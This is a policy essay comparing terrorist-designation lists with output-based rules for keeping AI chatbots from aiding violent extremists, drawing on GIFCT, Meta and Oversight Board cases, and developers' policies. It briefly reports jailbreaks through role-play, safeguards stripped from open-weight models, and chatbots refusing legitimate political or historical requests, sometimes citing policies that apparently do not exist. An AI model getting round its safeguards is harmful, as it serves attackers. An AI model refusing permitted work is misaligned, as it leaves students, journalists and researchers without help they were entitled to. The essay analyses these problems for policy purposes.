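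Others defend lists with more reservations. Meserole and Byman (2019) told technology companies in *Terrorist Definitions and Designations Lists* that relying on other people's lists was "preferable to ad hoc adjudication", but advised caution with government lists. GIFCT's *Risk Mitigation in Applying Government Terrorist Designation Lists* calls them "a necessary reference point".

People in the same field who write about AI mostly recommend measures that don't depend on a list of names. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), which announced a test of 27 models, urged developers to treat terrorism as a separate safety category, test for it before release, and train models to refuse more than the most recognisable threats. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Saltman and Gilmour, who both work for GIFCT, suggested a common classification of how violent groups use AI.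 Czerwinsky and Macdonald's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) recommended tests that reflect the differences between jihadist, far-right, misogynist and nihilistic users. Like Heath, all of them would extend the wider system of testing and sharing.

### The arguments for lists

Tech Against Terrorism's main concern is legitimacy. It considers who is a terrorist a political question that democratically accountable governments should answer, rather than private companies. A designation has a basis in law, and in some countries a listed group can contest it. In 2023 the organisation found that the United States and Britain allowed appeals, while Australia allowed none but reviewed its listings every three years. It wants every designating government to publish its list, explain its procedure and let judges inspect the evidence.

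This argument applies almost unchanged to AI developers. Anthropic must already decide who is "associated" with terrorism to enforce its clause on material support, and a customer who disagrees has to appeal to Anthropic itself. Following government lists would spare a developer from judging each group, but a developer that sells worldwide must still choose which governments' lists to follow, and that choice is political too. Some governments have listed journalists and opposition parties. GIFCT advises companies to prefer lists with transparent procedures and to compare national lists with those of multinational bodies.

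Lists also make decisions more predictable. As an example of deciding without a list, Meserole and Byman cited Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who said in 2017 that he "woke up one morning and decided" to take the Daily Stormer, a white nationalist forum, offline. A company that follows a published list can apply the same rule to its next customer, and outsiders can check whether it has.

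CEP carried out such a check in January 2020, searching large platforms for the names of terrorist financiers on the UN list. Without special software, its researchers found around a dozen who apparently still had profiles. The Facebook accounts had gone by mid-February, and YouTube blocked one video at the end of March, but the other platforms had not responded by then. Nobody could run the same test on Anthropic's rule, because the company does not publish which organisations the rule covers. Meta's unpublished additions to its own list cannot be checked this way either, so this argument supports only public lists.

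Tech Against Terrorism adds that companies act more readily once a government has named a group. Its Terrorist Content Analytics Platform sends alerts only about designated groups, and platforms removed 94% of the material reported through it. They removed much less of the far-right material, which the organisation thinks is probably because fewer governments agree on those groups. The type of platform may also matter. Tech Against Terrorism (2021) acknowledged that some "alt-tech" services shelter terrorist content in the name of free speech, but it expected designation to change their behaviour too.

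A third reason for using names is that they can supply information the text lacks. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a letter appealing for donations to feed displaced families. The letter contains no threat, slogan or call to violence, so a rule based only on the text would allow it. If the money goes to a banned group, the chatbot has helped to finance terrorism. Schindler described organisations that had used crowdfunding sites to collect money for terrorist groups under the guise of charity.

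In *Terrorist Financing in the Age of Large Language Models*, a Royal United Services Institute briefing from February 2026, Blazakis argued that AI could produce fundraising appeals very quickly and tailor them to different people and cultures. He also tested the main models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to HSToday's *New Paper Examines How AI Could Be Exploited for Terrorist Financing*, these were limited tests of overt requests for help with terrorist fundraising or money laundering. They therefore give little indication of how a model would respond to disguised requests.

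Preparations for combat can look just as innocent. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, and found that they had used leading AI systems to deploy captured weapons, study failed attacks and devise new tactics. One of her examples is advice on jumping a motorcycle, which fighters needed to cross defensive trenches but which a model could give a stunt rider without harm.

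The group's name helps in these cases only if the developer knows that the group is involved. A fundraiser can leave the name out of the prompt and add the bank details later, and a fighter has no reason to mention Boko Haram when asking about motorcycles. The argument is right about what makes the help harmful, but it depends on information that a chatbot usually lacks.

The remaining argument is that lists help companies with little expertise of their own. Few small firms can afford terrorism specialists, and Tech Against Terrorism argued in 2021 that up-to-date lists let them act quickly and accurately. GIFCT's *Artificial Intelligence Working Group Report* (2025) found a similar weakness among AI start-ups and warned that terrorists target the least prepared services. The Terrorist Content Analytics Platform already spreads the cost of expertise. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A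 View from the CT Foxhole*, Adam Hadley explained that his analysts verify material before the platform archives it, hashes it and alerts other companies.

Meserole and Byman proposed a global database of possible terrorist entities, from which users could draw lists by their own criteria. Companies could then share research on a militia and still disagree about whether to ban it. Even a list that every developer adopted would not cover copies of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Tech Against Terrorism found that people can now remove the safeguards from the most powerful of these models within three days of release, according to HeadTopics' *UN Group Warns Governments on AI Radicalization Risk*.

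### Heath's proposal for sharing intelligence

Heath proposes closing some of the same gaps by sharing information about methods. His model is the information sharing and analysis centre, through which companies in one industry pool reports of security threats. Platforms, AI developers and governments would report what they had seen, analysts would validate the reports, and participants would receive the results. Government testing bodies in Britain and the United States could take part, as could the organisations that keep public databases of AI incidents.

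Sharing hashes is not enough for this, because a conversation in which a chatbot corrects someone's bomb design may leave no file to hash. Besides jailbreaks, the pipeline would handle tools for tracing where synthetic media came from and what Heath calls model misuse signatures. He does not define the term, but a signature could be a recurring sequence of prompts. If one developer noticed several accounts using the same role-play to obtain attack plans, others could try it on their own models and search for it in their logs.

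Heath's paid testing work and his publisher's funding from GIFCT give him an interest in these proposals, but others have reached similar conclusions. Hersman (2026) proposed an AI threat fusion centre in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. She also told the Washington Examiner, for its article *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, that the important information is scattered among intelligence agencies, companies and independent researchers. Czerwinsky and Macdonald want AI labs and social media platforms to exchange signals routinely, with contributions from researchers who watch the niche sites that are unlikely to join. They see promise in a group GIFCT set up for its members in early 2026 and in the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers.

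GIFCT plans a members' portal with threat indicators and scenarios that different developers could test in the same way. Its working group wants to trace campaigns across services without exposing personal information. That protects users, but it means a developer could learn about a technique without learning which customer used it. A developer that wanted to exclude a banned organisation would still need a list.

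### Where in an AI service a list could act

A developer could consult a list at five points, and the case for doing so differs at each.

| Place | What the developer would use the list for |
|---|---|
| Screening customers | Refusing an account or a sale to a listed group or its front |
| Filtering training data | Removing a listed group's publications before training |
| Teaching refusals | Choosing groups for examples of requests the model should decline |
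| Classifying prompts and outputs | Flagging conversations that involve a listed group |
| Limiting retrieval | Keeping a listed group's websites out of what the model reads or links to |

The case is strongest for screening customers, because screening depends on who the customer is, and entity lists are designed to identify people and organisations. Companies in other industries already compare clients' details with sanctions lists before a transaction, a practice known as due diligence, and American law gives AI developers reasons to do the same. Denying a listed group an account also prevents it from using the model for help with tasks such as writing a fundraising letter or learning to ride a motorcycle.

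A rule against serving listed groups achieves little if nobody enforces it. X's terms forbid selling subscriptions to anyone on the US Treasury's sanctions list. Yet The National's *Elon Musk's X selling subscription services to extremist groups, report says* (2024) described 28 accounts associated with sanctioned entities that had the blue check marks X gives to paying users. X removed several of the marks the same day. Schindler found that some crowdfunding sites only asked users to obey the law, which would require financiers to identify themselves. He supported a proposal to add email addresses, internet addresses and social media accounts to sanctions lists, but conceded that people can easily change them. Screening is therefore likely to work better on businesses and other paying customers than on free accounts opened under a false name.

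Retrieval is the next best place to apply entity lists. A chatbot that searches the web handles existing material from an identifiable source, much as a platform does. Saltman and Gilmour reported that researchers had combined a chatbot with a search engine and obtained a link to a store of al-Qaeda propaganda. A developer could block such sites by address without restricting the model's answers about al-Qaeda.

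A list could at least help AI labs identify terrorist groups' official publications in training data. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, has called for more pressure on labs to exclude terrorist material from that data, HeadTopics reported. He was responding to demands that Hugging Face remove unsafe models, so his suggestion would shift the burden to the labs. Exclusion has one advantage over refusals, because removing a model's safeguards does not give it documents it never learned from. However, a model with no exposure to a group's propaganda may be worse at recognising it.

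The case is weakest for refusals and classifiers, where the developer must judge both which group the prompt mentions and what the user wants. GIFCT's working group listed over-moderation and misclassifying free speech among the risks of filtering prompts and removing outputs.

### The keyword objection

A developer can easily turn a list of organisations into a list of forbidden words. A model that declined every prompt containing "Hamas" would turn away history students, journalists and content moderators. This is over-refusal, the rejection of a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. The filter would also miss many harmful requests. Czerwinsky and Macdonald criticised existing safeguards for concentrating on obvious names, slogans and prompts, when much extremist use of AI is less explicit.

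Defenders of lists reply that they have never judged content by whether it mentions a listed group. Hadley (2023) told a UN counter-terrorism meeting that Tech Against Terrorism deals only with content that a designated organisation has produced and officially branded. He accepted that this leaves out a lot of other material. GIFCT likewise reminds companies that an activist, an academic or a news outlet may have shared a terrorist group's post for good reasons.

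Hadley's rule would work well for files that users upload and pages that a chatbot retrieves. It doesn't cover answers the model writes itself, which carry no terrorist organisation's branding. For those, a developer could treat a listed group's name as a reason to look more closely, using what Saltman and Gilmour call contextual guardrails, which take earlier prompts into account. The model would explain why ISIS attracted recruits but would not write a recruitment speech for it. The list adds little to that decision, because a developer should refuse a speech recruiting people for murder whichever group it is for. The list matters more for a letter asking for donations, which is acceptable from an ordinary food charity but not from a front for a listed group.

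## The case for judging the output rather than the organisation named

Most propaganda, unlike that letter, is dangerous because of its wording, which is the first argument for output rules. A host has to classify what other people post, and the organisation behind a video is often the best clue to the video's purpose. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its developer can train it to avoid words that would, for example, persuade someone to join an armed group.

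### Who takes this view

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, contains a detailed rule of this kind (OpenAI, 2025). It prohibits content that praises, endorses or aids extremist agendas that promote violence, but allows factual or critical discussion in contexts such as news, history and education. Four sample requests illustrate the rule.

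Three of the four cases concern ISIS but call for different responses, so the group's name alone cannot determine the answer. A user who asks about the group should get an account of its origins and violence. If a user wants a pamphlet to draw young people into ISIS, the model should refuse to write it, even under a disclaimer, though it might explain how such pamphlets work. If a user is thinking of joining, the model should discourage it without lecturing.

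The fourth user asks for an example of dehumanising propaganda and an explanation of the harm it does. The model may quote a line if it labels the line as propaganda and criticises it. A chatbot can write that context itself, whereas on Facebook the person posting has to supply it in a caption.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have explained publicly why its rules contain no list of organisations. Anthropic comes closest in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), where it wrote that Claude learns why content is harmful instead of "simply memorising a list of banned topics", and so can recognise a harmful request disguised as role-play. Anthropic was writing about topics, but the same reasoning applies to organisations.

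Anthropic uses file-matching where it thinks the method fits, comparing uploaded images with hashes of known child sexual abuse material, but the report describes no equivalent for terrorist material. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists its extremism safeguards as testing with outside specialists, regularly updated evaluations, and procedures for the aftermath of an attack. Names matter in those procedures because staff follow public reporting to learn who the perpetrator was. Staff also review Claude's answers about the incident for anything harmful.

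Many safety researchers also define harm by what a model writes. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) audited the definitions in 17 safety taxonomies, benchmarks and policies. Of the 144 categories they could code, 104 described the model's output, 25 the user's intent, and 15 the user's condition or the effect on the user. The violent-crime category in Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, covers responses that enable, encourage or endorse such crimes, whoever commits them. Egal and Taskin coded Anthropic's usage policy as entirely about the user's intent, presumably because it tells customers what they may not use Claude for.

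Their sample included many child-safety benchmarks, so the proportions are a poor guide to the whole industry. They also consider the emphasis on output a defect, because it leaves no category for a child who mentions being abused. A developer that looks only at its model's answers could similarly miss a user who is moving towards violence but asks for nothing prohibited.

Output rules can also distinguish degrees of harm, whereas a list only shows whether an organisation is on it. *XGUARD* (2025), a benchmark by Abishethvarman and colleagues, grades answers on a five-level scale: refusal, ambiguous material, passive sympathy, open propaganda and help with an attack. A tester can then treat a sympathetic paragraph as a less serious failure than an attack plan.

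Among counter-terrorism bodies, the Christchurch Call Foundation has criticised lists most directly. Its *Approaches to Defining Terrorism and Violent Extremism* (2026), part of a template policy for classifying text, noted that governments created designation lists for financial sanctions and intelligence sharing, not for policing the internet. The Foundation warned that lists miss lone attackers and emerging groups and may reflect politics, and it advised companies to treat them as one signal among many.

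The foundation is also helping to build a benchmark that scores whole conversations. Windeler and Rice, in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, described simulated users who glorify attacks, argue for violent extremism or justify violence as a response to their grievances. They cited evidence that safeguards can break down in long conversations. A developer may therefore have to apply an output rule to the whole exchange as well as to each reply.

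### Four requests under both rules

Suppose four people each ask a chatbot for something different. One asks for a history of a listed group, another for a recruitment leaflet for that group, a third for the same leaflet for an invented group, and the fourth for a manifesto in the style of an attacker who belonged to no group. A developer could use a crude list rule that blocks every listed name, or a more careful one, like Meta's, that allows neutral discussion of listed groups but prohibits support for them.

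| Request | List rule | Output rule | Where each errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of a listed group | The crude rule blocks it; the careful one allows it | Allow | The crude list rule turns away students; a loosely worded output rule can do the same |
| Recruitment leaflet for that group | Refuse | Refuse | Both can turn away a teacher who wants a specimen for a lesson |
| The same leaflet for an invented group | Allow, because the name is on no list | Refuse if it recruits for violence | The list rule supplies a reusable leaflet; the output rule may turn away a novelist |
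| Manifesto in the style of an attacker with no group | Allow, unless the list includes individuals and the user names one | Refuse if it justifies or urges violence | The list rule misses most such requests; the output rule may miss a text with no clear ideology, or turn away a playwright |

Invented groups are the hardest case for a list of terrorist organisations. A user can have a chatbot write persuasive material for a made-up group, then replace the name with a real one in seconds. A developer can't fix this by adding names to the list, because people can always invent new ones.

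An output rule covers the leaflet only if the rule's wording does not depend on a real organisation. The Christchurch Call Foundation's template prohibits recruitment to terrorist or violent extremist groups and communities, and defines the actors concerned as those that engage in terrorism or violent extremism. An invented group does neither, so the recruitment category, read literally, would not apply, although the template's separate ban on incitement might. The novelist presents the opposite difficulty. A leaflet full of references to an imaginary kingdom is of little use to a real recruiter, but one about immigrants in a present-day city could be handed out unchanged. To tell them apart, the model has to consider how easily someone could reuse the text.

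Careless drafting can also turn an output rule back into a list of forbidden names. *SAGE* (2025), a framework for evaluating model safety, has a category for language that "refers to or promotes" extremist groups and gives the use of their names as an example. That wording covers any history of al-Qaeda. The foundation's template exempts educational writing, except for detailed accounts of an attack's tactics, including how the attacker obtained weapons. A serious historian might want to include those details, so even a carefully considered output rule can block legitimate work.

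The manifesto matters because many recent attackers have had no organisation behind them. Judy Korn, who runs the Violence Prevention Network in Europe, told a TikTok forum that the sharpest rise was in violence with unclear or nihilistic motives, according to Fosse 107's *How violent extremists are thriving online*. She said nihilistic extremism does not trigger traditional content filters because it has no ideology beyond destruction and chaos. Output rules limited to ideological violence may also miss it. The foundation's definitions of terrorism and violent extremism both require an ideological, political or religious aim, and OpenAI's rule refers to "extremist agendas". A developer would need a general prohibition on promoting violence to be sure of covering a manifesto that praises killing for its own sake.

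### GIFCT's AI working group

GIFCT's working group on AI made recommendations that fit this approach, although it did not set out to choose between lists and output rules. GIFCT convened the group in 2025 alongside groups on investigations and young people. The three groups had 178 participants from 40 countries. Of these participants, 39% came from civil society, 38% from technology companies and 23% from governments. GIFCT published one table of affiliations for all three groups, so readers can't tell from it who worked on AI. The table includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft but not OpenAI. Anthropic has separately confirmed that it takes part in the AI group.

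The group's report includes a matrix that ranks nine threats by likelihood and impact. The scores reflect the participants' expertise, their discussions, and evidence from completed and foiled attacks.

| Stage | Threats in the matrix |
|---|---|
| Mobilisation | Finding information on weapons or tactics; planning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; planning other attacks and setting up infrastructure for cyberattacks; rehearsing attacks in virtual environments |
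| Radicalisation | Translating, refining and mass-producing propaganda; evading moderation; spreading material through AI-assisted networks; using chatbot personas to form attachments |
| Recruitment | Analysing networks and audiences to find vulnerable people |

The group considered weapons of mass destruction a less likely but higher-impact use of AI, and recruitment less common than mobilisation or radicalisation. All nine entries describe something a person does with AI, regardless of which organisation the person supports. The report cites attacks in New Orleans, Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Pirkkala, Finland, whose perpetrators reportedly used AI for planning or ideas. Someone planning an attack alone has little reason to mention a group to a chatbot.

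A separate table lists safeguards. Before launch, developers can red-team the model, train it on examples of extremist material, and add layers that refuse harmful requests. After launch, they can filter prompts, detect and remove prohibited outputs, and act on user reports. The table also includes outside review and technical protection against tampering with a model. Its examples include Microsoft's Prompt Shield, which detects attempts to bypass safeguards, and software that looks for unusual behaviour in chatbot logs.

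The table includes neither hash matching nor an entity list. The omission is suggestive because the organisation's best-known tool is a hash database, but the group described the table as a snapshot and not exhaustive. A company could also use either method as part of the "TVE-specific detection tools" (TVE means terrorist and violent extremist) that the table does list. The group found limited evidence on whether companies use the listed safeguards enough or apply them too widely, and concluded that the safeguards can rarely stop a determined person.

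Translation, one of the threats in the matrix, is a difficult case for output rules. OpenAI's Model Spec allows models to translate, summarise or classify text that a user has pasted in, even if the result would otherwise be prohibited. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the text and that many other tools can process it. The exception is useful to moderators and researchers, who handle extremist material every day. But a translated ISIS leaflet can reach readers who could not understand the original. The message is someone else's, so the model's position is close to that of a host, and a hash or an organisation's branding could help to identify the source. Under the exception, the model may not add prohibited material or clarify harmful instructions, and OpenAI reserves the right to take further precautions.

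GIFCT states that its working groups' reports come from independent experts and do not necessarily represent its own views or those of its members or board. That separation is incomplete here, since GIFCT's Skip Gilmour is one of the report's three named authors. None of the new working groups for 2026 focuses on AI, according to *GIFCT’s 2025 Working Groups Deliver Multistakeholder Outputs Progressing Safety Efforts Online* (Charley G., 2026). One of them covers terrorist financing and may consider how to apply the UN's sanctions list, which is a more natural use for names.

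### Vague words and published definitions

The main objection to output rules is that words such as "promote" and "extremism" are much vaguer than a list. Nobody can look up whether an essay supporting armed revolt against a military government promotes extremism, so the developer decides, and its political sympathies or fear of bad publicity may influence the decision. The system cards Heath examined contained no definition of extremism to limit that discretion.

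OpenAI acknowledged a broader version of this problem in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. It said it did not want to train models to obey or reject instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A rule against aiding extremist agendas requires some of the same moral judgments, though on a narrower range of questions.

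The reply is that developers can publish their definitions and worked examples, so that outsiders can argue with the rule and test whether models follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) provides a method for testing models against their developers' published guidelines, and cites OpenAI's rule on extremist content as an example.

The Christchurch Call Foundation's template precisely defines a violent extremist movement as one that promotes ideological, political or religious aims, advocates or uses violence to achieve them, and tolerates, supports or uses violence against civilians or civilian infrastructure. An essay defending the bombing of a market would meet the last condition, but one defending attacks on the military government's soldiers would not. The template also defines eight types of prohibited content, with examples of each, and most of these are rules about output. OpenAI's *User guide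 for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with ROOST, explains how a company can give a policy like this to an open-weight classifier, which then applies it to text.

The foundation tested its template on that classifier in April 2026, using 170 items. The classifier allowed all 44 permitted items and caught 114 of the 126 prohibited ones. The lack of false alarms is encouraging for people who worry about vague rules, but 44 items are too few to show how often false alarms would occur in practice.

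Five of the 12 misses happened because the classifier did not recognise a lesser-known group. These misses fell under recruitment and material support, where the same invitation or appeal may be innocent if it comes from someone else. The foundation therefore recommended adding a reference list of groups and perpetrators, or training the classifier further. In a chatbot, the same gap would matter most when a user asks for something like an advertisement for an obscure group's chat channel.

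Written definitions had reduced the room for judgement, but the classifier and the foundation's experts still disagreed on four other cases. In each, the classifier identified potential harm but did not classify the text as terrorism or violent extremism. The texts concerned violence against women and immigrants, and accelerationism, the belief that violence should be used to hasten society's collapse.

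OpenAI's published examples also leave the harder cases open. Most are about ISIS, which few governments would defend, and in the sample reply to the would-be recruit, the model supports its warning by citing the group's US, UN and EU designations. None involves a militia that one government has listed and another supports, where the model would have to judge the violence without an agreed designation to cite.

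## The case against extending the platform system to AI

Whatever a developer decides about such a militia, the main concern of civil-liberties critics is whether people outside the company can check the decision. They argue that the platforms' lists and shared database have caught lawful speech along with propaganda, that outsiders can rarely find out why, and that AI developers would be copying a system that still has these faults. Lawyers and digital-rights groups made most of this case before ChatGPT existed.

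### Content cartels

*The Rise of Content Cartels*, by the legal scholar Douek (2020), gave the argument its best-known name, "content cartels". These are arrangements in which platforms jointly remove material or people "without adequate oversight". Unlike ordinary cartels, they publicise their cooperation, and governments often demand that cooperation.

Douek traced the model to PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the researcher Hany Farid developed in 2009 to recognise known images of child sexual abuse. Almost everyone agrees on what those images are and that platforms should remove them. In 2016 governments wanted a similar tool for terrorist material, but technology executives hesitated because the definition of such material was so contested. One predicted that governments "would all come knocking" once they heard of a central database. European legislators threatened regulation, and by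 the end of that year the companies had announced the database that GIFCT now runs. By 2020 politicians and researchers were proposing similar cooperation against foreign influence campaigns, deepfakes and hate speech.

Douek identified four problems with cooperation between platforms. First, mistakes spread, and it becomes harder to tell who is responsible for them. If one platform wrongly labels a video as terrorist, others are more likely to remove it, and the person who posted it cannot tell where the error began. Second, cooperation makes decisions look better founded than they are. After the Christchurch attack, companies cited the 800 or so videos they had shared with each other as evidence of progress, but outsiders could not tell whether these included legitimate news reports. Third, large companies gain power because small ones adopt their judgements. Fourth, users who see the same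 material disappear everywhere may think that many companies independently reached the same conclusion.

The intelligence channel that Heath proposes for AI developers could carry the same risks. Suppose a historian repeatedly requested ISIS speeches, and one developer mistook the requests for a propagandist's and shared the pattern as a sign of misuse. Other developers might then block similar requests, and the historian would not know which company to complain to. The analysts in Heath's plan would catch some errors, but the historian would still have no part in the process.

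Douek thought some cooperation could be justified where material is illegal and fairly easy to define, and where small companies cannot build the tools to find it. One of her examples is JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site that a Polish man ran alone and that ISIS supporters had adopted. He couldn't moderate Arabic and could have removed all Arabic content, but joining GIFCT gave him a less drastic option. She also thought shared tools might suit footage of extreme violence, such as the Christchurch video.

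Douek wanted each company to make and defend its own rules on material that is legal but contested, such as "glorification of terrorism". Her criticism applies to a large part of GIFCT's database, because glorification is by far its most common behavioural label, although some of that material may also be illegal. Where companies do cooperate, she proposed "centralized remediation", under which a successful appeal on one platform would correct the shared record, so the user would not have to appeal to every other member.

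### Warnings about the shared database

Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group, had raised several of these objections the day after the companies announced the database. In *Takedown Collaboration by Private Companies Creates Troubling Precedent* (2016), she accepted that the lack of automatic removal after a match was important, but she worried about the incentives the database would create. Once a leading company had marked a video as among the worst terrorist material, any other company that kept it would have to explain why, and might face a legal argument that it had received notice. Small companies would find it easier to block every match. Llansó also expected governments to press for more categories, since the companies had not set a clear limit on what the database could include.

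When the platforms were preparing to extend the database beyond mainly Islamist material, she told Reason (2021) that "the risks of mistaken takedown only increase" as it grows. But critics had also objected to the narrow focus. In February 2020, 18 human-rights and digital-rights organisations, including CDT, complained that they saw no sign of GIFCT looking beyond Islamist extremism. Adding far-right material addressed one objection but added to the other, because it reduced that bias while also meaning that platforms shared more judgements about contested speech.

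In their letter (CDT 2020), the organisations explained why they would not join GIFCT's advisory committee. They feared that their presence would be "window-dressing". Governments had seats on the committee, and the organisations expected them to use their influence to get lawful speech removed under company rules, without going to court. Daphne Keller of Stanford later similarly complained that the founding platforms had built an opaque system for applying "rules that aren't the law" (quoted in Stanford CIS, *The Future of Free Speech Online May Depend on This Database*).

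The signatory organisations asked for an independent assessment of GIFCT's effect on human rights and an outside audit of the hashed material. GIFCT now publishes far more about the database than it did in 2020, including counts by label. Auditors would still need the original files, so the signatories suggested that GIFCT or its members keep an updated collection of them. Auditors could then check the labels, but somebody would have to store and protect a large archive of terrorist propaganda.

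David Kaye, then UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, said that terrorist content, unlike child abuse imagery, requires companies to make fine legal decisions about what counts as incitement or glorification, as Douek reported. In 2019, Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then UN special rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, warned against deputising companies to police loosely defined terrorist content, according to Just Security.

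The critics' evidence of wrongful removal is extensive, but little of it concerns the shared database. Douek cited the Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of human-rights abuses and had lost more than 100,000 videos to deletions by YouTube. She also described a French government unit that sent the Internet Archive more than 500 addresses of supposed terrorist propaganda. The addresses included a collection of Grateful Dead recordings and Project Gutenberg's page of out-of-copyright texts. These cases show that companies and governments make large mistakes, but without an audit neither side can say how many mistakes GIFCT's members have passed to one another.

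### The record on Meta's platforms

Critics know more about Meta's list of dangerous organisations because The Intercept published a full leaked copy in 2021. The list named thousands of people and groups, including terrorists, drug cartels, rebel armies and musical acts. Most entries in the tier with the strictest speech rules were Muslim, Arab or South Asian. White American militant groups were disproportionately placed in the most lenient tier.

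In August 2023 The Intercept reported on an internal memo in which Meta called its ban on praising anyone on the list a "catch-all policy approach" and acknowledged that it "also removes social and political discourse". An outside audit that Meta commissioned had already concluded that the company's moderation violated Palestinians' human rights by stifling political speech, and had singled out this policy. Palestinians can hardly discuss their own politics without mentioning Hamas, a group Meta bans.

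Meta responded by replacing its ban on praise with a ban on "glorification" and permitting references to listed groups in 11 contexts, including elections, peace agreements, humanitarian relief, news and satire. Users had to make the context explicit. Mona Shtaya of the Tahrir Institute for Middle East Policy welcomed the direction of the change but objected that this requirement left the work of moderation to users, who are not language experts or historians.

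Meta's internal examples suggest that moderators would also have found the new line hard to follow. They were to delete a post arguing that the September 11 attacks would not have happened without American aggression abroad, even though the rules allowed analysis and commentary. But they were to keep a post that responded to the Taliban's advances by calling on the United States to reassess its strategy in Afghanistan. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said he could not see a general principle in the examples.

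Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals (DOI) Policy Update* (2024) acknowledged feedback that the old definition of praise had been too broad. The update also merged Meta's three tiers into two, and parts of it made the rules stricter. Ángel Díaz, a law professor, had told The Intercept that the old third tier, made up largely of right-wing militias and conspiracy networks, was exempt from the ban on glorification. Both remaining tiers ban it, so the ban now applies to any group from the old third tier still on the list.

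In *Footage of Moscow Terrorist Attack* (2024), the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, ruled on a case involving an attack that nobody disputed was terrorism. On 22 March 2024 gunmen killed at least 143 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue in Moscow, and ISIS-K, an affiliate of ISIS, claimed responsibility. Meta designated the attack that day. Its rules prohibited footage of the moment of a designated attack if victims were visible, even when a bystander had filmed it and the user who posted it condemned the violence.

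Two Facebook users posted clips from the same video, apparently filmed by a bystander. One asked what was happening in Russia and offered prayers for those affected. The other wrote that terrorism had no place in the world. Meta's staff had already reviewed another user's copy and added it to a Media Matching Service bank, an internal store of known material that works much like GIFCT's database. The software matched both clips and removed them within minutes, before either had 50 views. Meta had configured it to ignore captions and not to penalise the users.

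The third post contained a still image of the gunmen and their victims, with a message of support for the Russian people. The matching software missed it for reasons the Board could not establish. A human reviewer removed it the next day, after about 6,000 views, and Meta barred the user from creating content for 30 days. All three users appealed to Meta, and its reviewers rejected the appeals.

On 19 November 2024 the Oversight Board agreed that the posts broke Meta's rule but ordered the company to restore them behind warning screens. The majority found no clear risk that the posts would radicalise anyone. It thought access to the footage was especially important because the Russian state controlled much of the country's media and was suggesting that Ukraine had been involved. A minority would have upheld the removals to protect the dignity of the victims and their families, but it too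 thought the posts were unlikely to incite violence. The Board had earlier overturned the removal of a video showing the aftermath of a 2022 attack on a church in Nigeria.

In *Footage of Terrorist Attack in Moscow Bundle* (2024), Meta promised to restore the posts within seven days. The Board also wanted Meta to allow such footage generally, behind a warning screen, when victims are not identifiable and users are reporting or condemning an attack. In January 2025 Meta was still assessing whether it could do this and expected to give a fuller update in 2026. It worried that supporters of the attackers would reuse the footage. It had separately decided to remove all prohibited footage, without penalising users, for a longer period after each attack, and to consider the user's purpose only after that period.

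These three posts show how matching can discard context that a policy elsewhere treats as decisive, though they are too few to show how often Meta gets such cases wrong. An AI developer that checked attachments against hashes could make the same mistake with a journalist who uploaded the Moscow video and asked for a description of the gunmen's weapons. A chatbot receives the journalist's question along with the file, but that helps only if the developer lets the model consider the question before the file is blocked.

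### What is different about a refusal

The Moscow users knew what Meta had taken down, and they could turn to an independent panel when the company rejected their appeals. When a chatbot refuses a request, the user is in a weaker position, partly because there is no finished post to review or restore.

European human-rights law subjects restrictions imposed before publication, known as prior restraints, to especially close scrutiny. *The digital prior restraints* (Vargas, 2025) describes a widespread argument that upload filters are prior restraints because they stop material before anyone sees it. A chatbot's refusal comes even earlier, before the text exists. The comparison is imperfect, though, because an upload filter stops people from publishing something they have already made, while a chatbot that refuses to write an essay leaves them free to write it themselves. The comparison fits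 better when a user asks for help with existing material, such as translating a witness's statement about an attack.

Models also often refuse requests without identifying the rule behind the refusal. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, researchers asked ten models to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The study tested political criticism, not extremism, but the kinds of refusal it found would matter for either. Some refusals were very short and gave no reason. Others cited a policy that apparently did not exist. For example, a model might say that it did not criticise named leaders such as Xi Jinping, then write the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump. The Board cautioned that a model's account of its own refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause. A scholar whose question about Hamas goes unanswered therefore can't tell whether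 the developer prohibits the answer, the model misunderstood the question, or the training had an unintended effect.

Then there is the matter of appeals. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives figures for accounts that the company bans:

| January to June 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 42,000 |

Anthropic thus reversed its decision in roughly one in every nine or ten appeals. The figures cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its services, so they don't isolate extremism cases. They also can't be used to calculate an overall error rate, because there were only about 3.5% as many appeals as bans, and people with a good case may be more likely to appeal. But tens of thousands of users persuaded the company to change its decision.

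Anthropic describes no equivalent process for a refused answer, and it publishes no comparable count of refusals it later judged mistaken. Its European transparency reports cover complaint handling, but only for certain features of Claude.ai. A user can explain the purpose of a request and try again, which is much quicker than a formal appeal. But the same model then assesses the explanation, which a propagandist could also give, and the company may never learn that a legitimate user gave up.

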